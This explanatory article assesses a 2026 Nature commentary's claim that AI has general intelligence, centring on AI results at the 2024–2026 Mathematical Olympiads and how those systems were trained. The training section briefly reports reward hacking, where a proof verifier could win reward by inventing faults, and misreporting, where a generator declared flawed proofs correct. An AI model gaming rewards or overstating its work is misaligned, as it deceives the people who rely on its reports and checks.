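# Olympiad gold and hard problems solved across fields as evidence that AI has general intelligence

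## What did the Nature commentary claim, and what part do hard problems play in it?

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of mental task, with depth in each. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what else it requires. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has general intelligence at roughly human level. In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that such machines already exist. They cited fluent conversation, but their main evidence was success on difficult problems: gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six proof problems for school students, and PhD-level work in several fields.

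The article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) gives its answer in the subtitle, "The evidence is clear". Its lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, is a philosopher of science. His co-authors are Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist; and David Danks, who works on the ethics, psychology and policy of AI. In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson reports that the four had discussed the question at length over the previous year and that *Nature* invited the piece.

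The commentary is a five-page opinion article, not a research study. An old guide for contributors, Nature's *Other submitted material*, describes the journal's commentaries as "often provocative expert opinion pieces". Martin Peterson, who found the argument convincing, also noted that it is "a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper" in a reader comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. This doesn't count against the reasoning, because experiments can't settle what the word "intelligence" should cover. But the case is only as good as the results it takes from other work.

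Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the claim before Chen and colleagues did, writing in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023 that AI had already achieved generality. The science journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that they based this on the ability of the language models of the time to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They were arguing from the breadth of AI's abilities. By 2026, Chen and colleagues could also cite AI's record on hard problems as evidence of depth.

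### The machines and the ways people test them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training to improve the outputs. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

A reasoning model is an LLM that has learnt to write out long intermediate working before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that didn't write out its working answered "sugar cube", then gave a strained reading of each line to make it fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle,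 checked each against the clues, and chose coffee beans.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and the training procedure adjusts it towards attempts that score well. The method suits problems where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, which is probably one reason reasoning models have improved so much in those fields.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while solving a problem, rather than during training. Using more of it often improves the answers, so *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, treats disclosure of the amount used as a condition of any fair comparison between systems.

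A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, by late 2025 leading models had passed 90% on a benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and 80% on one of graduate-level science questions. Such scores can mislead if the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination, because the model may remember answers it could not have worked out. A contest that sets new problems every year is less exposed to this problem.

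### Breadth, depth and a long list of things left out

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They consider both breadth, meaning ability across several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong rather than superficial performance within those domains. They draw no exact line, because they think "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Instead, they reason from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations".

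Musser treats depth and breadth as independent dimensions, noting that calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but could barely put a sentence together. A machine that won Olympiad medals and did nothing else would be narrow like the calculator, however hard the problems. Gold medals can therefore support only the depth part of the definition, and Chen and colleagues need strong results from other fields to show breadth.

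Much of the article argues against proposed requirements for general intelligence. It need not be perfect, because human experts have gaps even in their own specialisms, and it need not master everything, because no individual can do every cognitive task. It also need not work like a brain, which is only one possible design for a mind, or outperform a human. On the last point, Johnson reports Chen's complaint that the debate "often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence".

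The four also do not require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They do not require independent goals either, so an LLM may answer only when asked, like the Oracle of Delphi, and still count as intelligent. They do not count the vast amount of data an LLM needs to learn against it, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

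Several readers at Daily Nous thought the commentary moved too fast here. Will Conner wanted much more argument for setting autonomy aside, because he thought, plausibly, that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. Daniel Story found something "shifty" in how the commentary treats the body. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when a critic points out that some human cognitive tasks involve movement, it attributes the objection to anthropocentric bias. Story has a point. The word "almost" allows a system to lack motor control, but the informal definition doesn't say how many human abilities a system may lack before "almost all" stops being true. Stricter definitions settle this in different ways, so whether a machine qualifies can depend on which one is used.

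### Three tiers of evidence

The four consider three tiers of evidence rather than looking for one decisive test. Johnson describes the tiers as "a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence". The lowest is the Turing-test level, which means basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is the expert level, which means gold-medal performance at an Olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in multiple domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is the superhuman level, which means revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026, the four judged that the best LLMs had met the first two. They did not require the third, because few humans make revolutionary discoveries and nobody denies that the rest have general intelligence.

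The lowest tier is named after Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then pick the human. (Benjamin Bergen co-wrote this paper; Leon Bergen, also of San Diego, co-wrote the commentary.) The interrogators picked the LLM GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

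Jones and Bergen give good reasons not to rely much on that figure, remarkable as it is. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when a prompt told it what sort of person to imitate, but only 36% without those instructions. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. Interrogators most often made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. A machine passes partly by hiding the abilities that the expert tier covers. The successful persona was a nerdy 19-year-old with limited knowledge of the world, and interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of a human were among the most accurate.

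Hard problems avoid most of these faults. Someone marking a proof has no reason to care whether its writer seems likeable or human, and mathematicians and examiners set the standard for people before any LLM existed. Hard problems also test an objection that five minutes of chat can hardly test. Critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. A freshly written Olympiad problem is a fair test of that prediction. Bengio and colleagues record that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, which contradicts at least the bluntest form of the prediction.

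The argument therefore depends mainly on the expert tier. After a quick look at the article, Patrick Lin worried at Daily Nous that it depends crucially on behaviourism (roughly, the view that to have a mind is to behave in certain ways) and on the Turing test. Without the Turing test, the case for LLMs loses little, since the Olympiad and PhD-level problems remain. Lin's worry about behaviourism is harder to answer, because every tier consists of things a system does.

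However, the mathematical and scientific parts of the expert tier come with marks and pass rates, while practical and creative reasoning, which extend furthest beyond exams, have nothing comparable to a medal cutoff. Bengio and colleagues, who published in the same month and drew on evidence from before December 2025, credited AI systems with solving "well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level". They listed problems that need novel insight among the things that most experts thought the systems could not do.

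That second judgement was out of date within months. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, by November 2026. Even the top tier, which Chen and colleagues had set aside, is now open to debate. But "well-posed" and "exam-style" still fairly describe much of the evidence they had when they wrote.

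### The argument, premise by premise

With the definition and the tiers in place, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they do. We watch their behaviour, talk to them and see how they solve problems, and we do not look inside their heads to verify that they understand.
3. No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates.
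4. The same standard should apply to machines.
5. The best current LLMs hold a conversation, perform at gold-medal level in mathematics, solve PhD-level problems in several domains, and reason competently about practical and creative matters.
6. So, by the standard we apply to one another, the best current LLMs have general intelligence.

Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, picked out Premise 1 as the important step, though it looks too obvious to need stating. Chen and colleagues know that some people doubt whether general intelligence exists, even in humans. They call this view coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", and they suppose that Turing would have shared their assumption. Easwaran was not convinced, noting that Turing's famous paper asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. The doubt about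 whether general intelligence exists has some force. If people have only a set of separate skills that happen to occur together, then a machine that is very good at some of them has just those skills, and there may be no general intelligence for it to have as well.

Premise 3 makes the argument cumulative, so neither one medal nor one silly mistake can settle whether AI has general intelligence. But additional results strengthen the case only to the extent that they are independent of one another. If Olympiad proofs, physics questions and programming tasks all draw on a single skill, such as solving clearly stated problems with checkable answers, then high scores on all three add less evidence than they seem to.

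Philosophers object most strongly to premise 4. Tim Maudlin argued at Daily Nous that knowing what produced an answer is relevant evidence, so the same performance may rightly persuade us about a person but not about a computer. Other critics have since published related objections.

Chen and colleagues write that current LLMs exceed what we ask of humans, because we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". This is plainly true and strengthens their argument, but it also shows how odd their central evidence is. Hardly anyone could win a gold medal at the IMO, and we do not think less of the general intelligence of those who could not. A medal is at most a sign of general intelligence, not part of it. We scarcely need that sign for a person, whose general intelligence we take for granted from the start, but we rely on it almost entirely when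 judging a machine.

### What the argument leaves open

Some open questions concern the facts behind premise 5. How much a gold-medal-level score shows depends on how hard that year's problems were, who marked the answers, how much test-time compute the system used and how closely its training resembled the contest. It also depends on which system earned the score. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2025 Olympiad systems as specialised for mathematical problem-solving, and one of the two was an experimental model that OpenAI had not released. If one machine wins the medal and a different one answers the chemistry questions, neither has shown both breadth and depth, which the plural "current LLMs" obscures.

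It is also unclear what a high score measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the ability itself, so a good score on mathematics problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning" without further argument. Inferring general intelligence from mathematical reasoning is a larger step still, which depends on whether skill at one kind of hard problem carries over to other kinds, and on whether a system that can solve problems posed by others can also discover something new.

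Chen and colleagues compare an LLM's false statements to human false memories and biases, which do not disqualify people from having general intelligence. They may be right, but Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at some basic tasks, and people don't usually err in this way. If evidence for general intelligence accumulates, so should evidence against it. The three tiers, as Johnson sets them out, list successes but include no rule for how much failure on an easy task should offset success on a hard one.

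People still disagree about what counts as AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser noted at the time that by some older definitions it had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. A perfect Olympiad score would not settle which of these definitions to use.

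## What did AI systems score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and how hard was the test?

The IMO began in 1959 and is open to school students under 20, who compete in national teams of up to six. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems with only pen and paper. They must write out proofs, and each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Competitors are highly selected. The United States, for example, chooses its six through contests that about 300,000 students enter each year, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the team (*Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO*, 2026).

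Evan Chen (not the Chen who led the commentary) helped with the marking in both years and describes it in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The markers, called coordinators, try the problem themselves and then write a scheme that gives points for particular steps. They read the students' scripts in their original languages and meet each team's leader to agree on the scores. Partial credit can be scarce. On the 2024 problem that Chen marked, about a snail dodging hidden monsters, most scripts got 0, 1 or 7.

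IMO medals depend on rank. Joseph Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) sets out the rules, under which about half the contestants win a medal, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold. The cutoff moves with the difficulty of the paper, so "gold-medal level" doesn't refer to a fixed amount of mathematics. The IMO's *Results* table lists the gold cutoff as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

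### From silver to full marks in two years

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Unlike students, the systems needed experts to first translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, according to a DeepMind statement that the blogger Simon Willison quotes.

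A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Both were LLMs that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both companies said they had kept to the contest's time limit. The score was exactly the gold cutoff. The IMO table lists 72 student golds among 630 contestants, though press reports such as Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* gave the number as 67. Evan Chen counted 45 students tied on 35, so 27 students scored higher than the AI systems, including five with full marks.

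Other companies did nearly as well with machine-checkable proofs. The mathematician Emily Riehl notes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the start-up Harmonic posted such proofs for five problems and that ByteDance solved four. Like DeepMind in 2024, both companies needed specially written versions of the questions and days of computation.

MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on contest problems too new to be in their training data, summarized their results on the same problems in July 2025 as "Not Even Bronze". The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or about 13 points, when a bronze medal required 19. Siddhartha Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, remarked that this still made it "clearly smarter than me (and perhaps most working mathematicians)". The project's paper, *MathArena* (2025), covers some 50 models and 162 problems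 from seven competitions. It ranks GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above the top 1% of human participants overall, yet no model reached 40% on the 2025 IMO. Scores were lower there because the Olympiad grades proofs, while many competitions ask only for a final answer, which a model can reach by an argument that would lose most of the marks at the Olympiad.

The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, produced the first perfect scores by AI systems. GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media firm RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese), each scored 42, a mark that only seven of the 666 students reached. RedNote's entry, dots-note-3.0, was a test version and the lightest model in its family, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026). The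 gold cutoff was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). This is consistent with the official British scores on the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) page, where a student with 29 took gold and one with 26 took silver. The two AI systems scored 13 points above the cutoff, whereas AI systems had only matched the gold cutoff a year earlier.

Public models had also caught up. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42.

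### What the organisers certified

The IMO's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's 2025 answers by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects". But Luong and Lockhart note that the review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Dolinar said the IMO could not confirm how much computation was used, whether humans had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

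One of that year's graders objected to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), the grader's blog post about the contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is different from sending them through the full process under the people who led it. The post also describes employees of an AI company approaching graders with laptops at the dinner after the closing ceremony, hoping for marks on the spot. Both complaints seem fair, but they don't give much reason to doubt the score of 35, since the president of the IMO vouched for it.

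OpenAI had no such backing and marked its own entry. *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) and other outlets reported that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree unanimously. OpenAI's choosing its own graders is a reason for concern, but it also published the proofs, so anyone able to follow them could look for mistakes. The proofs were oddly written, and Ernest Davis, quoted in the roundup *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), compared them to an unpractised speaker muttering reassurances to himself, but nobody seems to have found a mistake in them.

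In 2026 the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to submit their solutions within a set time, and sent them to the organisers for marking. RedNote said that the rules banned any human intervention. This arrangement was stricter than OpenAI's in 2025, though the description comes from the companies. The IMO's *News* (2026) page for late July covers the closing ceremony and the new Fields medallists, but has no announcement of AI scores.

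The 2026 tests of public models are weaker evidence, because the people who ran them also arranged the marking. The most careful account is *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the software company Cline. Its graders compared each proof with a rubric and a reference solution without knowing which model had written the proof. Cline warns that small differences, such as a reworded prompt or an extra attempt, can change the scores.

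A score can also depend on extra attempts made before grading. In MathArena's 2025 test, each model made 32 attempts at a problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winner was graded. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but the score reflects the tournament as well as the model.

### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

The 2025 score of 35 points was less impressive than it looked, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who has coached the US team. On his scale, known as MOHS, an easy Olympiad problem rates about 5 and a "brutal" one 50. An IMO paper usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, but the 2025 paper was lopsided.

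| Problem | Field | Rating | Epoch AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight cracks it; the models struggled with the geometry and got through with algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A grind, and the models ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works, and the models took it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with a fair number of cases to check |
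| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Straightforward |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Very hard; no model found even the right answer |

Five problems on the test were rated 25 or below for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. One was rated 50, a rating only two other problems had received in that time. The test therefore had no problems in the range that could have distinguished an impressive system from a very impressive one.

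Problem 3 illustrates what "obvious" means here. A function f takes positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, and f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every such f and every n. The natural first move is to substitute particular numbers. Setting a = b = n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. More substitutions show that either f(n) = n for every n or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

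In the second case, suppose that some odd prime r divides f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r in the condition shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r does too. But r also divides rⁿ, so it cannot divide rⁿ − 1. Hence f(n) must be a power of 2, and a little more work gives the answer, c = 4. OpenAI's model made essentially this argument. Evan Chen, who normally feels lucky to solve a problem in this slot within four and a half hours, woke at five with jet lag and had a full solution by six.

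AI systems had already solved harder problems than these. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. No model did well at first on the March 2025 USAMO, the US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty, but by May a version of Gemini had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals showed improved reliability rather than a new ability, since the models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. It counted this as a real achievement because software can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so the models had to assess the rigor of their own proofs.

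The ratings are one man's opinion, as Epoch AI admits, but the students' results support them. The cutoff of 35 is the joint highest since 1995, and 45 students tied with five problems solved, as one would expect if the first five problems were manageable and the last was extremely hard.

The analysis is weaker in ranking problems by how hard people find them. Problem 1 was the easiest on the paper for humans, but no public model solved it in MathArena's test. It concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points, and a person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Problem 3, rated 25 for difficulty, was the only one that any public model solved consistently, by Evan Chen's reading of the MathArena results. Riehl wrote that the public models produced no completely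 correct solution at all, which conflicts with both Chen's account and Epoch AI's. If machines find different problems hard, solving Problem 1 may have been more of an advance than its rating suggests.

### Why the obvious answer to Problem 6 is wrong

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles, of any sizes, that can be placed without overlaps on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

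The natural idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered. The squares above it then form a staircase that takes 2,024 strips to fill, one for each row it occupies. The staircase below takes another 2,024, for a total of 4,048. Moving the uncovered squares at random tends to break up the space and increase the number of strips, so the diagonal looks like the best choice.

A 4 by 4 grid shows that placing the gaps along the diagonal doesn't give the fewest tiles. The diagonal needs six tiles, but five are enough if the gaps in rows 1 to 4 are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. One tile then covers the four middle squares, and four tiles of two squares each fit around it like the blades of a pinwheel.

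The saving grows with the size of the grid. Since 2025 is 45 × 45, the full-sized version has 44 × 44 = 1,936 large square tiles with single gaps between them, and 176 smaller tiles around the edges, for a total of 2,112. That is just over half the obvious answer. A full solution must also prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles.

Epoch AI inferred from the absence of any partial credit that no LLM even found the right number in 2025. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and the company's Alexander Wei said it "knew" it didn't have a correct one. Recognizing this is useful for a mathematician, but the Olympiad gives no points for it.

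Problem 6 required abstraction, a new idea and a long chain of steps all at once, so the models' failure on it did not show which of these they lacked. The failure ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI would have learnt more from a slightly easier problem of the same kind. The actual results only allowed it to place the models' ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal" difficulty.

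### What full marks in 2026 add

Judging by the students' marks, the 2026 paper had the hard problems that the 2025 paper lacked. Five of the six British contestants scored 0 or 1 on each of Problems 3 and 6, though their team tied for eighth out of 117. According to IMO records, four students on the winning Chinese team solved Problem 3 and five solved Problem 6, while on the second-placed American team two solved Problem 3 and four solved Problem 6. Most of the world's best young mathematicians could solve four of the problems, but far fewer could solve all six. The British student who scored 29 won gold with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem.

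Epoch AI's verdict on 2025 still holds as a description of the evidence at the time, but its upper limit is out of date. A year after every system failed on the one hard problem, several systems solved every problem on a paper with at least two hard problems. The marks don't measure how much creativity those two problems required, and they may have been easier than the tiling problem. But it is no longer true that AI systems win Olympiad golds by collecting only the accessible points.

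The Nature commentary by Chen and colleagues appeared in February 2026, between the two contests. It correctly cited gold-medal performance, but this sounded stronger than it was, because the best IMO result by an AI system at the time was five easy-to-medium problems, solved by experimental models. By July, AI systems had surpassed that result, which strengthened the commentary's evidence.

The contest has lost most of its use for measuring the best AI models. In 2025 the sixth problem was so much harder than the fifth that the results couldn't show where the models' limit lay, and in 2026 the best models solved every problem. Das concluded that the frontier of AI "has officially moved well past IMO math". His own test was informal, but two perfect scores under the organisers' marking make his conclusion hard to dispute.

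### Would the students have done better under the machines' conditions?

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, warned in July 2025 against treating AI ability as a single quantity. He wrote that a tool's ability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources it gets and how people report its results.

Terence Tao illustrated how much the test format matters by imagining changes to the human contest. Suppose the students had days for each question, or their team leader put them in a machine that sped up time. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, let the students use textbooks and the internet, or steer them away from dead ends. All six students on the team might work on the same problem together, or each submit a solution to the leader, who would enter only the best. If no solution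 was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had entered. Tao wrote that under some of these formats, a student who might not reliably win bronze could reliably win gold. He declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method had not been disclosed before the competition.

Several of his changes match what AI companies did. DeepMind's 2024 systems received rewritten questions and had days to solve them. Its 2025 model pursued several lines of thought at once and combined them, which resembles a team conferring. Its instructions also included general tips on IMO problems. Riehl made the same complaint about models that write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Even a small hint can help a great deal. One participant in the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* said that merely including the number 6 anywhere in the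 prompt for the 2025 contest's fourth problem would count as cheating.

The companies answered that they had followed the human rules in the important respects. Wei listed OpenAI's conditions as two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet. A colleague, Noam Brown, said the model was a general one, not built for the contest, though that claim depends on how the company trained it. Luong and Lockhart likewise pointed out that their model worked from the official wording within the time limit. These answers don't address the difference in speed. A computer can do far more in four and a half hours than a student can, and neither company disclosed how much computation it had used.

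*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* offers a better reply, arguing that nearly any high school student given most of the advantages on Tao's list would still score zero. The conditions matter when comparing models with each other or with medallists, but they can't explain how a system wrote five correct proofs.

That seems right, and Tao's warning still applies to the comparisons he had in mind. A professor at Tao's university reported getting a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that scored 31% in MathArena's test, by organising its work in stages, without further training. If the same model can score 13 points or 35 depending on how it is set up, a ranking of models partly reflects their set-ups. The claim that AI has "gold-medal level" ability has the same weakness, because the medal ranks people who all worked under the same rules.

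The part of the objection about brute computation is weaker now. Tao imagined his time machine as expensive and energy-intensive, and in 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that the computing behind the medals had been very expensive too. In Cline's test a year later, a DeepSeek model reached the gold cutoff for 12 cents.

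## How do the systems solve such problems, and how much was preparation for the contest?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the proofs their systems wrote in 2025, but said little about how they trained those systems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model that solved the same five problems. The other two companies may have worked differently, but the methods they have mentioned (reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, parallel attempts and some way of grading proofs) also appear in DeepSeek's account.

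### Training a model to mark proofs, then to write them

In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually rewards a model when its final answer matches the known one. In about a year, this training raised models' scores from poor to nearly perfect on contests such as the AIME, an American exam in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The method rewards a model for reaching the right number even when its argument is bad, and problems that ask for a proof have no number to compare. Shao and colleagues found that models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

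They therefore began by training a verifier, an LLM that marks proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website where students share and discuss contest problems, favouring olympiads and the tests that countries use to pick their teams. An existing model wrote proofs, and mathematicians marked a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier had to list the faults in each proof and then mark it. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its mark and the mathematician's.

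That reward has a loophole, because a verifier can earn it by giving a bad proof the correct mark of 0 while inventing the faults. To close it, the team added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the mark. The average quality score of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, though the meta-verifier itself assigned those scores.

Only then did the team train a generator, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and check it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. So they made the generator follow each proof with a written assessment and a mark, and rewarded both parts. Leaving aside a check on the format, the reward is

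R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M

Here P is the verifier's mark for the proof, A is 1 minus the gap between that mark and the generator's own, and M is the quality of the written self-criticism. A correct proof that the generator marks as correct scores 1. A worthless proof that the generator marks as perfect scores 0, but if the generator honestly gives it 0 and argues that mark well, it scores 0.24, so admitting failure is rewarded, though much less than succeeding. The prompt also contains the threat "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

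OpenAI said its model "knew" it had no solution to Problem 6. The company has not published the reward it used in training, but DeepSeek's reward suggests how a model can learn to report its failures, because it rewards the model for doing so. DeepSeek's generator usually identified the real faults in the proofs it could not complete.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and marking its proofs by hand took longer. The team automated the marking by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. In the last two rounds of training, AI models produced the proofs, the marks and the checks on the marks, with no human marking. The team reports that in spot checks the marks agreed well with expert opinion.

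### From many drafts to one answer

A trained model seldom solves an Olympiad problem in one attempt. DeepSeek's can write at most about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) in a single response, which is often too few for the hardest problems. For those, Shao and colleagues used a search:

1. The model writes 64 separate proofs.
2. It checks each proof 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks before any revision.
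3. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the best average marks and pairs each with eight of its criticisms, preferring those that report a fault.
4. The model rewrites the proof once for each criticism, producing up to 512 new proofs, which join the pool.
5. The cycle repeats until one proof passes all 64 of its checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof. Besides the five IMO problems, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

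Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a similar effect without any training. Yang is the professor at Tao's university who reported the gold-level score with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini allows 32,768 tokens of working per request, and it nearly always used them all on its first draft without finishing. Huang and Yang therefore prompt the model to review and improve the draft, which gives it another 32,768 tokens. They then instruct the same model to mark the proof strictly, separating critical errors from gaps in justification, and the model revises the proof in response. They repeat this cycle and accept a proof only if it passes five checks out of five.

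With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. In MathArena's test, the same models had scored between 21% and 38%, even with 32 attempts each. Huang and Yang do not say how many runs each success took, and they judged the proofs themselves, although they published them in full. Better evidence comes from MathArena, which independently ran their public code with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, held after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the code, which would have ranked third among 434 contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 92nd.

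Much of the ability was therefore already in the public models, and repeated checking made it reliable. But checking did not supply missing ideas. On Problem 6, the tiling problem, the procedure with Gemini produced a false proof that the obvious answer of 4,048 was the best possible. The proof relied on the assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of the one in another.

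### Provers whose work a computer checks

A specialised prover, a system built to prove theorems and little else, avoids unreliable marking by writing its proofs in Lean. It starts with the statement as a goal and applies tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be shown. For instance, in a proof that some prime is larger than n, one tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The prover must then show that p is larger than n. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore also 1, which no prime can do. When no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof.

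AlphaProof, the core of Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, treats proving a theorem as a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network suggests promising tactics and estimates how far each position is from a finished proof, and a search explores the best branches. The system loses a point for every tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

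AlphaProof needed many different problems to practise on, but few existed in Lean. The team used an LLM to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Bad translations did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. The main training used about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

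For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them until it can solve the original. This training used hundreds of chip-days and raised the share of past IMO problems solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. Google DeepMind (2024) reported training AlphaProof on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad, then on variants of the contest problems during it.

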